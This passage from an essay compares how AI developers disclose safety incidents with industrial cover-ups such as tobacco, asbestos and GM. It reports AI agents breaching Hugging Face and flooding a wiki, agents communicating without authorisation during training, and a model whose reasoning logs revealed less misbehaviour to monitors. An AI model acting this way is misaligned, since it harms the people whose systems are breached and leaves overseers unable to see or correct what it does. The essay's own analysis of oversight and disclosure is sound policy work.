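Discovery requires someone who can sue, and a danger that has not yet hurt anyone has no injured claimant. The suits against OpenAI described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) concern harm that has allegedly already happened, with several claiming that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes. A state can sometimes sue without being a victim itself, as California did when it accused OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. Alabama's attorney general did not need a lawsuit to issue a subpoena in August.

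The best-documented results so far reveal much less than an internal safety file would. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to seal conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She let the company hide only instructions for making weapons and one name, basing her decision on the public's right to see court records. In the large product cases that Reuters studied, judges who sealed evidence had mostly given no reason. But a customer's conversations show little about what the company's own tests had found.

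California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The attorney general's office did obtain one figure that nobody outside the company had known, a count of more than 80 incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and that every major AI developer has identified the same problem. Minnesota needed nearly four years to get the tobacco companies' papers and settle its case, so it is too early to judge what discovery will produce here.

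### Testing from outside

Anyone can question a released model, much as Mark Hood could buy an ignition switch. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model, running with reduced safeguards, that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an outsider testing ChatGPT that month would have been testing a different model.

Researchers can sometimes work from the traces that agents leave. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how a group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The group rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and needed no access to the model. The posts stood out because the site was so quiet, and the same number might have gone unnoticed on a busier one.

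Other questions require the developer's own records. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run. Nobody could have learned that from the finished model alone. Independent researchers could try to repeat such a run, but training a large model takes computing power that few universities can afford.

Academics also have financial and career ties to the industry. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. The industry's control over research is still weaker than Robert Kehoe's near-monopoly on lead research, since the wiki researchers published their findings before OpenAI had acknowledged the episode. But for unreleased models, the companies hold nearly all the data, as the lead industry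 once did.

### Logs, investigators and employees

AI developers can record their systems' actions in far more detail than a chemical company can record what happens to its waste. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it still had the logs of past runs. But the company mostly decides whether to keep such records. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the New York Times and other news organisations have accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its data. They have asked the judge to punish the company in that case, which is about copying rather than safety.

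A log of an AI's reasoning is also useful only if the reasoning is informative. Developers monitor the steps that a model writes out before it acts. When OpenAI tested a later model, Astra, it found that these steps could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before, so a developer could keep every log and still miss the danger.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved, and they published their own report. This is closer to GM hiring Anton Valukas than to the foreign governments' inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes, because a company that commissions one investigation can decline to commission the next. State attorneys general can demand documents without the company's consent, but their job is to enforce the law, so OpenAI has reason to answer them as cautiously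 as it would any other opponent in court.

Employees are still the people most likely to know about hidden dangers. Since September, any OpenAI employee has been able to flag a case of misalignment and ask the company to publish it, although technical staff decide whether to publish. Boeing's employees also had an official channel, but they did not use it to report the test pilot's slow reaction.

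Staff in this industry also change employers more freely than Sumner Simpson's secretaries did. Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues to found Anthropic, a direct rival. People who move know a good deal about what can go wrong, so a developer will find it hard to keep a whole type of problem secret, but they can't easily take the evidence with them. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists leaking to the media, taking documents, and using a former employer's confidential papers at OpenAI as misconduct. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity, he provided an informed opinion, whereas Merrell Williams had provided 4,000 pages of documents.

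### Delay against pace

A delay of a given length may matter more in AI than in older industries because the product changes so quickly. METR measures this change with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months under a stricter standard of 80 per cent success.

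If the horizon doubles every four months, then over a delay of D months it grows by a factor of

2^(D ÷ 4)

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 97 days | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Tumbler Ridge, 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| GM from spring 2012, 20 months | 32 times | 7 times |
| Boeing from June 2016, 29 months | about 150 times | about 18 times |

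A 20-month delay like GM's would cover five doublings in the length of task AI models can manage. If a model could manage one-hour tasks when its developer found a problem, its successors would be able to manage 32-hour tasks by the time the public heard about it.

These figures are much less certain than they look. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not confirm the last doubling in that example. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Its tasks are mostly software work, and people cannot rely on a system that fails half the time. The trend may also slow. Above all, the calculation shows how far the technology might move during a delay but not how much harm the delay would do, since a model that can do a task 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous.

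PFOA was the same molecule in 2001 as in 1970, so the old memos that Robert Bilott found still described what people were drinking. An AI model report published 20 months late may describe a model the company has already withdrawn. Its successors may have lost the flaw, or they may have kept it and become more capable. The essay on "forever chemicals" notes that its own analogy is limited because small changes can make a model much safer or less safe. Outsiders therefore need the developer's latest findings as well as its old ones, but the methods that made the asbestos and tobacco files public mainly supplied old ones.

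### Latency, reversibility and uncertain evidence

AI harms take different amounts of time to come to light. A break-in may be discovered within days, as it was at Hugging Face, while bias in hiring software may emerge only when somebody compares thousands of applications. The industrial record suggests that break-ins will come to light sooner, and the incidents of 2026 fit that so far. Each person who sues over a slow harm may struggle to prove its cause, as people did with PFOA.

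An AI developer can undo some mistakes more easily than an asbestos company could. It can switch off a model on its own computers in minutes, and OpenAI quarantined the one behind the Hugging Face breach, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some of the harm that AI researchers worry about would be permanent. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". If they are right, the usual sequence of victims, investigation and reform offers little protection against that danger, because people may not be able to repair the damage afterward. That sequence is a better guide to AI if the employees are wrong.

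Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the evidence is harder to interpret than a count of tumours. A developer may test a model in an artificial setting and get a result that depends heavily on the method. Staff can then disagree in good faith about whether they have found a danger sign, as GM's engineers did about a loose key, and a historian would struggle to fix the knowledge date. Exxon's early climate research is probably the closest parallel, since its scientists were also forecasting harm that nobody could observe yet. But independent scientists could check Exxon's forecasts with their own models and public measurements of the atmosphere. They couldn't check a developer's forecast about an unreleased model without access to it.
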